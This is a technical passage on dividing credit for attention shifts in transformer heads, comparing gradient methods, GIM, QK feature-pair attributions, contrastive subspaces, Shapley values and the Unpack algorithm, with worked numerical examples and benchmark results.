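Saturation is one of two reasons the gradient can vanish. If a single key holds almost all the attention, every product $a_ja_k$ is tiny. At the final state of the redundant head, the slope of the weight is 0.000045, so a gradient estimate predicts that removing a term lowers the weight by 0.0003, while the actual drop is 0.018.

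The other reason is self-repair, where the differences $g_j-g_k$ cancel because the keys carry equivalent information, even if the weights are far from saturated. Edin and colleagues prove that if all keys with weights above a threshold $\epsilon$ have the same $g$, the slope for each such key $j$ is at most $\epsilon a_j$ times the sum of $|g_j-g_k|$ over the remaining keys.

Saturation also occurs at the low end of the curve. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after its logit increases by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. The required increase is 8 in the joint head, so one term of 6 is not enough and two are more than enough. In the redundant head, the required increase is about 2.

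### Gradients at a higher temperature

Edin and colleagues' remedy, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes the gradients but not the forward pass. On the backward pass, it divides the attention logits by a temperature of 2 and recomputes the softmax. This flattens the weights, so keys carrying different information have more effect on the gradient. For three keys with logits 5, 5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0, the product $a_1a_3$, which determines the size of the gradient, rises from 0.0017 to 0.019.

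The adjusted gradient is meant to approximate what happens when several logits change together. Edin and colleagues compare the problem to a firing squad of two soldiers. The victim dies even if one soldier is stopped from firing, so testing one soldier at a time would find both innocent. But the adjusted gradient can restore a lost signal without recovering its full size. In the final state of the redundant head, a temperature of 2 raises the slope to 0.0066. The two terms would then get at most 0.08 together, although they produced a shift of 0.881.

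GIM also freezes the divisors of layer normalisation and halves the gradient wherever two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied together. Suppose an input of 3 gives a query of 12 and a key of 15. Their product is 180, but the gradient estimate of the effect of zeroing the input is 360, because the input contributes once through the query and once through the key. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that halving is too coarse for a component that contributes more to one factor than to the other.

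They tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which measures how well a method finds a circuit, the set of connections a model uses for a task. The tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and indirect object identification, where the model must choose which of two names completes a sentence. The models range from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark keeps only the highest-ranked connections, at several circuit sizes, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. GIM's average score was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best variant of integrated gradients and 0.93 for plain gradients. Scores can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out connections that work against the right answer. On a second measure, which ignores the sign of the attributions, GIM and integrated gradients tied.

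The benchmark also includes exact patching of one connection at a time, in three settings. Exact patching scored 2.30 against GIM's 2.24 on GPT-2, but on Qwen-2.5 it scored 1.21 against 2.02 on the names task and 0.85 against 2.47 on multiple-choice questions. Exact patching uses no gradient approximation, so its low scores on Qwen-2.5 fit the view that changing one connection at a time misses interactions.

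To find direct evidence of self-repair, Edin and colleagues selected important attention rows in which at least two keys had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal $g$. Removing the two largest attention logits together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each separately. They found such rows in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on thresholds chosen for illustration and do not measure the share of all attention rows affected.

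The case for the temperature adjustment itself is weaker than the benchmark scores suggest. Edin and colleagues removed each modification in turn on a related task, ranking input tokens by importance. One measure was how far the model's answer dropped when whitespace replaced the top-ranked tokens. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the average over five models was 0.66 both with all three modifications and without the temperature adjustment, but 0.47 without the frozen divisors and 0.31 without the halving. On a second measure, where lower is better, removing the temperature adjustment worsened the average from 0.13 to 0.18.

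### Later tests

Zhang and Wang tested GIM against activation patching of one attention head at a time. On 12 of 13 combinations of model and task, GIM's estimates for the five most important heads were worse than those of attribution patching, Nanda's fast approximation that multiplies the change in each activation by a gradient. For GPT-2 on the names task, GIM's error was 55%, compared with 18% for attribution patching. But in a separate comparison with 20 prompts on Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%, so the result depends on the set-up.

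These tests do not refute self-repair, because GIM is meant to capture the joint effect, while the tests measured the effect of one head alone. By that measure, a Shapley credit of 0.440 in the redundant head would also be badly wrong, since removing one term causes a drop of 0.018. Zhang and Wang likewise conclude that the two methods have different objectives, but they do show that GIM's scores poorly predict the effect of patching a single head.

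Their correction adds the second-order term of a Taylor expansion to the gradient estimate. For the redundant head, this would raise the estimated effect of removing a term from 0.0003 to 0.0011, still far below 0.018, because a parabola fitted on the flat part of the curve misses the steep part. They found a similar problem in Pythia-410M on the names task, where a single correction increased the error from 22% to 47% and five smaller steps reduced it to 18%. Another method, EAP-GP, replaces the straight path of integrated gradients with one that adapts to the model. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, describes it as useful where the straight path crosses saturated regions, though it takes roughly twice the computation.

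*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) measured interactions in GPT-2's circuit for the names task, which earlier researchers had worked out by hand. With prompts designed to isolate the detection of repeated names, some heads contributed almost entirely through interactions. Heads with the same function had interactions of similar sign and size, which could help narrow a search for circuits. But the functional groups were already known, and heads in other models may not have such distinct functions.

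## Choosing the terms: feature pairs and subspaces of the query-key space

The constructed heads so far had their terms listed in advance. In a real head, the attention logit is a single dot product, and an analyst must choose how to break it into a sum before computing a Shapley value. Infinitely many sums give the same total. Splitting one term in two changed the credits slightly in the worked example, and drawing the boundaries between terms in different places can change them far more. Researchers have built terms from pairs of learned features, from subspaces that encode a known property, and from the algebraic parts of the logit formula.

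### Pairs of features

Researchers at Anthropic trace a language model's computation with attribution graphs. The nodes are features, which are directions in the model's internal vectors that often have a recognisable meaning, and the edges show how much one feature contributes to another. The first graphs treated attention weights as constants, so they could show that a head carried information between two tokens but not why it attended there. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with QK attributions, which write the attention logit as a sum over pairs of features.

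They begin by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of each layer. A sparse autoencoder approximates a vector by a few features from a large dictionary plus a fixed bias vector. Write $f_i$ for the activation of feature $i$ at the query position, $d_i$ for its direction, $b$ for the bias and $\varepsilon$ for the error the approximation leaves. At key position $j$, the activations are $g_l^{(j)}$ and the error is $\eta_j$. With $W_{QK}=W_Q^\top W_K$, and leaving out the factor $1/\sqrt{d_k}$, the attention logit is

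$$z_j=\Big(\sum_i f_i d_i+b+\varepsilon\Big)^{\!\top}W_{QK}\Big(\sum_l g_l^{(j)} d_l+b+\eta_j\Big).$$

Multiplying this out pairs the features, bias and error on the query side with the features, bias and error on the key side, giving nine groups of terms that sum exactly to the logit. A pair of features contributes $f_i\,g_l^{(j)}\,d_i^\top W_{QK}d_l$ at key $j$ and nothing at keys where feature $l$ is inactive. The pair's contributions at all the keys form one logit term.

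Three of the nine groups have the bias on the key side. Like a head's own key bias, these terms cancel in the softmax in the plain formula but not under rotary position encoding. Layer normalisation also prevents them from cancelling exactly, because it divides the bias by a different amount at each key position. A bias on the query side can affect attention even in the plain formula. In one prompt, Kamath and colleagues found it interacting with features for names on the key side, which suggests that the heads involved generally tend to attend to names.

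The error terms keep the sum exact, but they can distort the features' credits. Suppose term A of the worked example is a feature pair, and the autoencoder overestimates its activation so that the pair contributes 4 instead of 3 and the error contributes −1. Integrated gradients then gives the pair 0.570 instead of 0.428 and the error −0.143, although the head has not changed.

The list of terms is also long, since fifty active features on each side make 2,500 pairs, or 2,704 terms with the biases and errors. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by magnitude and examine the largest, but they do not divide an attention shift among the terms. An exact Shapley calculation over so many terms would be impossible.

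### Checking the colour of a banana

One case study by Kamath and colleagues compares two prompts. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. They expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence of this.

Tracing back from the answers, Kamath and colleagues found a feature for plausible properties of things that was active only in the yellow prompt, and a feature for discordant statements that was active only in the red one. Both received strong input from features on the token "banana". These input features varied somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the different answers. However, different sets of heads carried the information in the two prompts. They call the set in the yellow prompt concordance heads and the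 set in the red prompt discordance heads.

QK attributions traced the difference, in both sets of heads, mainly to interactions between colour features at the query and banana features at the key. The yellow-banana pair raised the concordance heads' logit and lowered the discordance heads', and the red-banana pair had the opposite effects. The same heads also seemed to check sums. For "18+5=23", a query feature for numbers five apart raised the concordance heads' logit at the token "5". When the prompt had a 6 instead of the 5, the feature's contribution became negative.

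To test the explanation, Kamath and colleagues changed the query-side input to these heads in the yellow prompt, strengthening one red feature and weakening one yellow feature. The concordance heads attended less from "yellow" to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Changing a "No" to a "Yes" through the concordance heads took a stronger intervention than changing a "Yes" to a "No" through the discordance heads. They suggest this may be because several concordance heads each check a different aspect of a statement, and every check must succeed for a "Yes". In a Shapley calculation with the answer as the payoff, these heads would then be jointly necessary.

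The two prompts also form a natural baseline and final state. When the prompt changes from red to yellow, a concordance head loses a negative red-banana term and gains a positive yellow-banana term. Because the intervention changed both features at once, it does not separate the effects of these two terms, but a Shapley value would divide the attention shift between them.

Other prompts involved several pairs at once. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", the attention to "Sue" came partly from a feature for "Mary" paired with a feature for the token after "Mary", and partly from features for names of aunts and uncles on both sides. The cross terms between these two pairs were small. In a shorter prompt about an Aunt Sally, removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of selected heads made the model predict generic aunt names instead of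 repeating "Sally". This required changing roughly 3–10% of all heads, or fewer than half as many when attention in the other heads was held fixed. Kamath and colleagues suspect that later heads otherwise compensate for the change.

The main limitation of QK attributions, acknowledged in the paper itself, is that they explain the logit of one query-key pair, whereas the attention weight also depends on the logits of the other keys. The method gives the terms, including negative ones, at every position, but finding the important inhibitory effects still requires manual inspection.

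### Rhymes, years and place names

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for studying attention heads across many texts, with QK attributions built in. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku performs a loose form of induction. In ordinary induction, a head at the second occurrence of a token attends to the token that followed the first occurrence, which the model can then repeat. In a rhyming text, this head attended from the second token of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before.

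Here the largest term paired an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, at the query, with a line break after an "ee" sound, at the key. For literal copying, it would instead pair "the current token is X" with "the token after X". The head then copied the line break literally, turning a feature for the line break at the key into a feature for producing one, so the inexact matching was entirely in the attention logit.

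A list of terms that is correct for one prompt may not generalise to others. For example, the model's tokenizer splits 1776 into 1 and 776, and another head attends from 776 to 1. The attributions pair a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the three-digit ending, which would fit every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a cut-off that neither the attributions nor the attention patterns had revealed.

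In a text about a trip to Zambia, a third head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word, "a", with a weight of 0.87. The largest term paired an Ivory Coast feature at the query with a Zambian feature at the key. An earlier head had written the Zambian feature there after attending from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia reduced the weight to 0.08.

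Luger and colleagues also tried the other 51 African countries, and the median weight was 0.27. A mismatch between countries usually raises the attention, as the feature pair suggests, but a typical mismatch accounts for only about a quarter of the shift from 0.08 to 0.87. The rest depends on something more specific to Ivory Coast, which could be a stronger interaction within the same pair or a contribution from other terms. A list sorted by size does not show which.

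Feature pairs can also be computed without a prompt. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) computes the logit between a query feature and a key feature directly from the model's weights, then applies a softmax over the key features to estimate what share of attention a query feature would give to each. In a running model, however, the softmax is over tokens, and features on the same token add their contributions to one logit before it is applied. The shares therefore describe the head's weights and cannot serve as credits for a shift between two prompts.

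### Subspaces found by contrast

Feature pairs depend on a trained dictionary. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead choose a property in advance and look for the directions in queries and keys that encode it.

For each query $q$, they take one key that matches it in the chosen property and one that does not, keeping everything else the same. They average the matrix $qk^\top$ over many examples of each kind and subtract:

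$$\Delta C=\mathbb{E}[qk^\top\mid\text{match}]-\mathbb{E}[qk^\top\mid\text{no match}].$$

A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, ordered by singular value. Lee and colleagues keep the top pairs needed to capture 99% of the sum of the squared singular values.

The subtraction works because everything except the chosen property cancels. Suppose each token carries two codes, $z_1$ and $z_2$, whose entries are independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. The products of $z_1$ with $z_2$ average to zero. The products of $z_2$ with itself are the same for matching and non-matching keys, so the subtraction removes them. What remains is

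$$\Delta C=W_QB_1\big(\mathbb{E}[z_1z_1^\top]-\mathbb{E}[z_1\bar z_1^\top]\big)A_1^\top W_K^\top,$$

where $\bar z_1$ is the non-matching code, and $B_1$ and $A_1$ are the matrices that embed the code in the query and key tokens. The bracket is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the rank of $\Delta C$ equals the number of entries in the code, provided the head has enough dimensions to keep them apart. The derivation ignores noise and assumes that keys carry no information about the answer the head must retrieve.

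Lee and colleagues tested the method on a single trained head whose codes they knew. The head received 16 items, each with two codes and one of ten labels, and a selector with the same codes as one of the items. The head had to attend to the matching item and output its label. The method recovered the correct number of dimensions for both codes as long as the head's query-key space had room for both. They then swapped the parts of two keys that lay in the recovered subspaces. Swapping both codes moved all of the attention from the original item to the other one, while swapping random subspaces of the same size had a much smaller effect.

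If the codes needed more dimensions than the head had, the head stored them in overlapping directions and the method no longer recovered the correct ranks. When the head had enough dimensions, it handled each entry of a code separately, so what the researchers had defined as one feature was several features for the head. Anyone computing Shapley values would also have to choose whether to count the whole code as one player or each entry as its own, and the choice would affect the credits.

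Lee and colleagues gave Llama 3.1-8B Instruct prompts that place nine objects in lettered boxes and ask which box holds a given object. A head can find the box by the object's place in the list (its order) or by the object's identity (lexical information). The order subspace usually had two or three dimensions and the lexical subspace nine or ten. Swapping either one between two keys moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it.

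Because the attention logits are linear in the query, splitting the query also splits the logits. Lee and colleagues project the query onto the order subspace, project what is left onto the lexical subspace, and keep the remainder as a third part. Multiplying each part by all the keys gives a vector with one entry per key, so the result is three logit terms:

$$z=z_{\text{order}}+z_{\text{lexical}}+z_{\text{rest}}.$$

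With three terms, an exact Shapley calculation would need only eight softmax evaluations. In Lee and colleagues' example, the head seems to rely more on lexical information than on order, though they note that the lexical subspace may contribute more just because it has more dimensions. The split leaves part of the logits unexplained. It also shows contributions towards wrong boxes, which would be easy to miss in the attention weights.

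### Which subspace to project out first

Lee and colleagues point out that if the two subspaces overlap, the shared part counts towards whichever one the analyst projects out first. They project out the order subspace first because it is smaller.

A two-dimensional example shows how large the effect can be. Let the order direction be (1, 0) and the lexical direction (0.6, 0.8), about 53 degrees apart. The query is (2, 1), the target's key is (1, 1) and the competitor's key is (0, 0). Without the scaling factor, the target's logit is 3. A query of zero gives both keys a weight of 0.5, and changing the query from zero to (2, 1) raises the target's weight by 0.453.

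| | Order | Lexical | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit term, order projected first | 2.00 | 1.12 | −0.12 |
| Logit term, lexical projected first | 0.80 | 2.80 | −0.60 |
| Shapley value, order projected first | 0.301 | 0.169 | −0.018 |
| Shapley value, lexical projected first | 0.118 | 0.420 | −0.086 |

The query, keys and attention weights are identical in all four rows, yet order gets more credit in one case and lexical information gets more in the other. The Shapley value averages over the orders in which terms change, but not over the orders in which an analyst projects out subspaces, because the analyst does that before defining the game.

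The unexplained part is not zero in either case, even though the two directions span the whole plane, so it does not necessarily come from a third feature. Its size also depends on the projection order. An analyst could average the terms over both orders or list the shared part as a separate term. Neither is obviously correct, but reporting the credits for both orders would at least show how much they depend on the order.

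### Weights, biases and positions

The terms can also come directly from the formula for the logit. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models* (Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa, 2026) does this with a small CLIP-style model, which learns to give an image and its caption similar vectors. Each image is a row of ten pixels containing one or two objects, with a caption such as "17 is on the left of 19", where the numbers stand for kinds of object. A class token added at the start of the row collects information through attention and represents the whole image.

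For the analysis, Yamamoto and colleagues used an image encoder with one layer, four heads and no layer normalisation. Write $X$ for the matrix of input vectors, one row per token. The logits before scaling then split into four terms:

$$QK^\top=XW_{QK}X^\top+XW_Q^\top B_K+B_Q^\top W_KX^\top+B_Q^\top B_K.$$

The second and fourth terms contain the key bias $B_K$ and are constant across keys for any given query, so Yamamoto and colleagues dropped them from the comparison. For the other two, they measured the standard deviation of each term's entries across the keys of the class token. The first term's standard deviation averaged 76%, 77%, 91% and 76% of the whole logit's in the four heads.

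These percentages compare the standard deviation of each term with that of the total, and they are not shares of an attention shift. They need not add up to 100%, because standard deviations do not add. If the first term's standard deviation is 76% of the total's and the rest is uncorrelated with that term, the standard deviation of the rest is 65% of the total's.

The spread also counts all keys equally, whereas the softmax gives the most influence to keys that already have attention. Suppose term A has entries 0, 0 and −10 for three keys, and term B has 2, 0 and 0. Term A has five times the standard deviation of term B. With both terms present, the first key has a weight of 0.881. Removing term A lowers this weight by 0.094, while removing term B lowers it by 0.381, about four times as much. The spread is also measured in a single state, so it can be large for a term that dominates the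 logits in both prompts but does not change between them. Such a term gets no credit for the attention shift.

Yamamoto and colleagues used the percentages only to decide which term to examine further, which is a reasonable use of them. Each input vector is the sum of a token embedding $E$ and a positional embedding $P$, so the first term splits again into four. The term $EW_{QK}P^\top$, which combines the query's token with the key's position, rose or fell steadily from left to right. In one head, this gradient made the class token attend mostly to the right-hand object, regardless of which object it was. Setting this term to zero in all heads reduced the model's accuracy at telling left from right to about 50%, although the model could still recognise which two objects were present.

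### The same logits in different terms

The class token always has the same embedding and position, so in a one-layer model its query never changes. The terms that combine the key's position with the query's token, the query's position or the query bias are therefore three fixed profiles over the same ten pixels. One could add these three into one position term and the three corresponding token terms into one content term, and both the six-term and two-term lists would be exact. The two-term list is enough to separate the effect of an object's position from that of its identity, while the six-term list also shows which part of the query produces the left-right gradient.

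Merging terms in this way can change the Shapley values but not the integrated-gradients totals, as with the split of term A in the worked example. Moving the boundaries between terms, as with the two projection orders, can completely change the credits under both methods.

An analyst comparing two images must also choose whether to match keys by position or by object. Suppose two objects swap places. If keys are matched by position, the position terms are the same in both images, so the token terms get all the credit for any attention shift. If keys are matched by object, following object 17 from left to right, the token terms stay fixed and the position terms get all the credit. The first calculation explains a shift in attention to a place, and the second explains a shift in attention to an object. Only the second would show the effect of the gradient that Yamamoto and colleagues identified,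 even though the gradient is present in both images.

### From the logit to the attention weight

A well-chosen list of terms does not by itself divide the attention weight among them. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) goes partway by decomposing what it calls relative attention, on the ground that a key receives attention only if its logit is higher than those of the other keys. In its toy model, inputs with a single relevant feature pair produced one significant contribution to relative attention late in training, but not early on.

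The prompt about Aunt Sally illustrates why the other keys matter. Kamath and colleagues found that attention to "Sally" came both from a general preference for names and from a preference for names of aunts and uncles. Suppose the first adds 4 to the logit of every name and the second adds 2 to "Sally" alone. The text also contains the name "Tom", and all other logits are 0. The list of terms at "Sally" is 4 and 2 regardless of how long the text is. The Shapley values, measured from a baseline with all logits at zero, are not:

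| Other tokens in the text | Final weight of "Sally" | Credit, any name | Credit, aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.879 | 0.127 | 0.419 |
| 50 | 0.794 | 0.496 | 0.279 |

In the short text, the main competitor is "Tom", and the preference for names raises both names equally. In the long text, fifty other tokens receive most of the attention at baseline, and the preference for names shifts attention from them to the names.

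## Dividing credit between queries, keys and values

An attention logit can change because the query changed, the key changed, or both did. The query comes from one token position and the key from another, so anyone tracing the change back through the network needs to know how much of it to attribute to each position. Queries and keys are multiplied together, not added like the terms of a logit, so the credit each gets for the change in the logit depends on which is replaced first, even before the softmax is applied.

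Suppose a query and a key have one entry each. If the query moves from 1 to 3 and the key from 1 to 2, the logit rises by 5, from 1 to 6. If the query changes first, it gets credit for 2 of the 5 and the key gets 3. If the key changes first, it gets 1 and the query gets 4. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives the query 3 and the key 2. Integrated gradients gives the same split.

Switching to log-odds removed the dependence on order for the logit terms of the worked example, but it does not do so here. With one competitor fixed at a logit of 0, the log-odds of the target's weight equal the target's logit, so the query still gets 2 or 4 depending on when it changes.

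### Why the two methods agree on a product

Let the query move from $q_0$ to $q_1$ and the key from $k_0$ to $k_1$. The query's effect is $(q_1-q_0)k_0$ if it changes first and $(q_1-q_0)k_1$ if it changes second, so its Shapley value is

$$\phi_q=(q_1-q_0)\,\frac{k_0+k_1}{2}.$$

For integrated gradients, the slope of the product with respect to the query is the current key, which moves evenly from $k_0$ to $k_1$:

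$$\mathrm{IG}_q=\int_0^1 (q_1-q_0)\big[k_0+\alpha(k_1-k_0)\big]\,d\alpha=(q_1-q_0)\,\frac{k_0+k_1}{2}.$$

One method averages the two ends of a straight line and the other averages the whole line, and the two averages are equal. The same argument applies to the key. A dot product is a sum of products, each of one query entry and one key entry, and under both methods the credit for a sum is the sum of the credits for its terms, so the result also holds for queries and keys with many entries.

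Multiplying out the change shows what the averaging hides:

$$q_1\cdot k_1-q_0\cdot k_0=(q_1-q_0)\cdot k_0+q_0\cdot(k_1-k_0)+(q_1-q_0)\cdot(k_1-k_0).$$

The last part is the interaction, which is 2 in the example, and each input gets half of it. Sun and Sundararajan (2011) write in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that investment analysts use the same three-way split to compare a portfolio with a benchmark: one part for the choice of asset classes, one for the returns within them, and one left over. Sun and Sundararajan object that the leftover part gives no insight, but there is a case for keeping it for attention. The three parts are ordinary logit terms when computed for every key, and the third would show how much of an attention shift required the new query and the new key together.

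Sun and Sundararajan prove that the two methods agree for every change of inputs if and only if the function is a multilinear function plus a sum of functions of single variables. A function is multilinear if no variable is raised above the first power in any product. Within this class, only one method meets a short list of conditions, including additivity and independence from the variables' units and zero points. For a plain product, we therefore don't have to choose between proportionality and demand monotonicity, which separated the methods in the worked example.

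One of their examples has three factors. A firm buys 5 units of a good instead of 4, the price rises from 1 to 12, and the exchange rate rises from 1 to 1.5, so the firm's spending rises by 86. Multiplying each factor's change by the slope at the final values gives credits that sum to 130.5. The Shapley value and integrated gradients both give about 8.6 for the amount, 62.3 for the price and 15.1 for the exchange rate.

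Shapley values and integrated gradients can disagree after the softmax because an attention weight is not multilinear. With the keys fixed, the logit is linear in the query, but the weight follows an S-shaped curve. In the one-entry example with a competitor at 0, the target's weight rises from 0.731 to 0.998. The Shapley value gives the query 0.169 and the key 0.097, while integrated gradients gives them 0.167 and 0.100. The gap is small here, but it can be large when terms oppose each other, as in the earlier cases.

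Averaging the factors of a product before dividing credit can also mislead. Sun and Sundararajan describe an advertiser whose price per click doubles for both search ads (from \$1 to \$2) and content ads (from 1 to 2 cents). Content clicks grow from 100 to 10,000, so the average price per click falls. Spending rises by \$299, and a division based on the average price gives price a credit of about −\$2,400. Computing the credits for each kind of ad and adding them gives price +\$150.50. Likewise, an analyst who wants an average over prompts should compute the credits on each prompt and average those, rather than average the queries and keys first.

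### Three players in one head

*Circuit Fingerprints* treats a head's queries, keys and values as three players and computes their exact Shapley values. Each player comes from either a clean prompt, such as "The capital of France is", or a contrastive one, such as "The capital of Italy is". The method runs the head on all eight combinations.

The payoff is how far the head's output points along a target direction. To find this direction, the method runs the two answers, "Paris" and "Rome", through the model separately, each without a prompt, and subtracts one last-layer vector from the other. It does this on the assumption that an answer token on its own already activates the pathways that would produce it. The three credits sum to the change in the payoff when all three inputs switch from the contrastive prompt to the clean one.

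These credits explain the head's output and not its attention weight. If the values stay the same, additivity gives the exact relation between the two. Let $\phi_Q(a_j)$ be the query's credit for the change in key $j$'s attention weight, and $u_j$ the component of that key's value along the target direction. The query's credit for the output is then

$$\phi_Q=\sum_j \phi_Q(a_j)\,u_j.$$

In the one-entry example, the query's credit is +0.169 for the target's weight and −0.169 for the competitor's. If the two positions have the same $u_j$, the query's credit for the output is zero, even though it moved attention. If $u_j$ is 1 for the target and 3 for the competitor, the query's credit for the output is −0.338, because it moved attention to the position that contributes less.

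When the values change too, they affect the credits of the queries and keys. Suppose the competitor's value component is 0 and the target's doubles from 1 to 2. The output rises by 1.264, of which the values get 0.882, the query 0.245 and the key 0.137. Each combination of query and key gives the same attention weights as before, but the query's credit rises from 0.169 to 0.245. A large query credit in *Circuit Fingerprints* therefore doesn't measure how much the query shifted attention.

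The method uses the credits as weights when it traces a head's inputs to earlier components. For each of the three inputs, it computes the share of the task-relevant change that each earlier component supplied, then combines the shares using these weights. To serve as proportions, the three credits must be divided by their sum, which is unstable when they have opposite signs. For example, credits of 3, −2 and 0 sum to 1, so the weights would also be 3, −2 and 0.

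The experiments covered the indirect object task, subject-verb agreement and multiple-choice questions in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama 3.2-1B and OPT-1.3B. One measure was the distance between the performance of the recovered circuit and that of the full model, averaged over circuit sizes, so lower is better. On the indirect object task, the method scored 0.06, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01 in the four models, while a baseline that uses integrated gradients scored 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.00. The method did worse than this baseline in all eleven combinations of model and task, most clearly on multiple-choice questions in Llama, where it scored 0.13 and the baseline scored 0.05. Compared with plain attribution patching of connections, it did better in one combination, the same in three and worse in seven.

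*Circuit Fingerprints* attributes part of the gap to its simplifications, since it considers only the final token position and ignores layer normalisation. Its stated aim is to show that the geometry of answer tokens carries circuit information, not to outperform the gradient methods. The scores also measure the whole procedure, so they don't show how much the Shapley weights contributed.

Another test subtracted and added the answer directions inside the model. At full strength on 100 indirect-object prompts, this lowered the probability of the correct name to 0.014, compared with 0.0 for activation patching. In Llama, a classifier assigned text steered with similar directions to the intended emotion 69.8% of the time, compared with 53.1% for text produced by a written instruction. For anger, however, steering did worse than the instruction, at 24.5% compared with 55.1%. These results are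 evidence that the directions affect the model's output, but they don't test how credit is divided between queries, keys and values.

A plot shows the division for GPT-2 small's heads on the indirect object task. Queries dominate in the name mover heads, which copy a name to the output, and keys dominate in the S-inhibition heads, which suppress the name that occurs twice. Earlier work using path patching (replacing what one component sends to another and measuring the effect) found that the S-inhibition heads act by changing the name movers' queries, which fits the first result. The second result fits less well, because that work traced the signal about the repeated name into the S-inhibition heads' values. The choice of payoff may explain the mismatch, since the payoff includes only what a head writes directly towards the answer, and S-inhibition heads work mainly through later heads.

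### Proportional division in Unpack

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) divides credit in proportion to contributions instead of averaging over coalitions. Its algorithm, Unpack, needs only one run of the model and no baseline. It starts with the output logit of a chosen token, credits each component with what it wrote towards that token, and passes the credit back until it reaches the input tokens.

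At an attention head, Unpack first divides the credit among the positions the head reads. A position's share depends on its attention weight and on how far its value points in the direction of the output. Using the attention weight alone would favour the first token of the text, which heads often attend to heavily although its value adds little. On 50 indirect-object prompts, the first token received the most credit 32% of the time when only the attention weight was used, and never when the direction was included.

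Each position's credit then splits into three branches, with a third each:

- The query branch follows the components that wrote to the query position, in proportion to what each contributed to the attention logit.
- The key branch does the same for the components that wrote to the position the head reads.
- The value branch also follows the components at that position, in proportion to the dot product of each component's part of the value with the whole value.

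Proportional division runs into trouble when contributions nearly cancel. In the worked example, the target's final logit of 1 is the sum of −4 from the unchanged part, 3 from A and 2 from B. Dividing one unit of credit in these proportions gives −4, 3 and 2, so the amounts grow at every step back through the network. Unpack therefore replaces the sum of the contributions $r_i$ in the denominator with

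$$\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i r_i\Big)\cdot\max\Big(\Big|\sum_i r_i\Big|,\;\beta\sum_i|r_i|\Big),\qquad \beta=0.8.$$

Here the absolute contributions sum to 9, so the denominator becomes 7.2 and the shares are −0.56, 0.42 and 0.28. No share can exceed 1.25 in size. However, the shares add up to only 0.14, so the step loses 86% of the credit.

Chen and colleagues tested the safeguard on 15 short prompts by deleting input tokens in order of credit. Without the safeguard, the ranking was no better than chance. Every setting of $\beta$ from 0.2 to 2 gave a correct separation on all 15 prompts, with no trend across the range. The safeguard's exact strength therefore doesn't seem to matter, at least for ranking tokens.

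The example also shows that Unpack measures something different from a Shapley value. Unpack gives the unchanged part the largest share, while a Shapley division of the attention shift gives it nothing because it is the same in both states. Unpack also gives the query branch its third of the credit even if the query would be the same on every prompt. A component that writes the same vector at every key position can get credit through the key branch, although its contribution cancels in the softmax.

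### Unpack's results

Chen and colleagues checked Unpack against the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. On 100 prompts, they started from the heads at the receiving end of known connections and ranked the earlier heads by credit, leaving out those in layer 0, the model's first layer.

| Known connection | Branch | Median rank | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads to name movers | query | 1 | 100% |
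| Duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition heads | value | 1 | 95% |
| Induction heads to S-inhibition heads | value | 2 | 96% |
| Previous-token heads to induction heads | key | 3 | 98% |

The ranking within each branch shows which components feed it. In the name movers' key branch, for example, the S-inhibition heads fall to rank 10 and appear in only 48% of cases. But the ranking doesn't show which branch matters most, because every branch gets a third of the credit by assumption. The duplicate-token heads also appear in the S-inhibition heads' key branch, at rank 4 in 91% of cases, so Unpack can't settle the disagreement between path patching and *Circuit Fingerprints* over these heads. Unpack could be combined with the Shapley method by replacing the fixed thirds with Shapley credits.

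Layer 0 was left out because its heads get a lot of credit whether or not the task is present. When Chen and colleagues replaced the prompts with ones in which no name repeats, one duplicate-token head's share of the credit flowing into the S-inhibition heads fell from 4.4% to 0.2%, while a layer-0 head's share of the credit flowing into the name movers rose from 13.1% to 16.7%. They compare the layer-0 heads to a bias term and conclude that a large contribution need not mean a large causal effect. Some of the layer-0 credit may come from the key contributions that cancel in the softmax, but the experiments don't separate out that part.

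Chen and colleagues tested five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They scored each component by how strongly it affects the attention logits of later heads, using the standard deviation over key positions so that contributions equal for all keys dropped out. They then subtracted the component's output from the input of all later attention layers and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within each layer, the rank correlation between the score and this drop in performance averaged 0.72 to 0.86 across the five models. The same test for the feed-forward layers gave 0.86 to 0.96. The scores don't involve the three branches or the safeguard, so the results support the additive view of the logits more than the rules for passing credit back.

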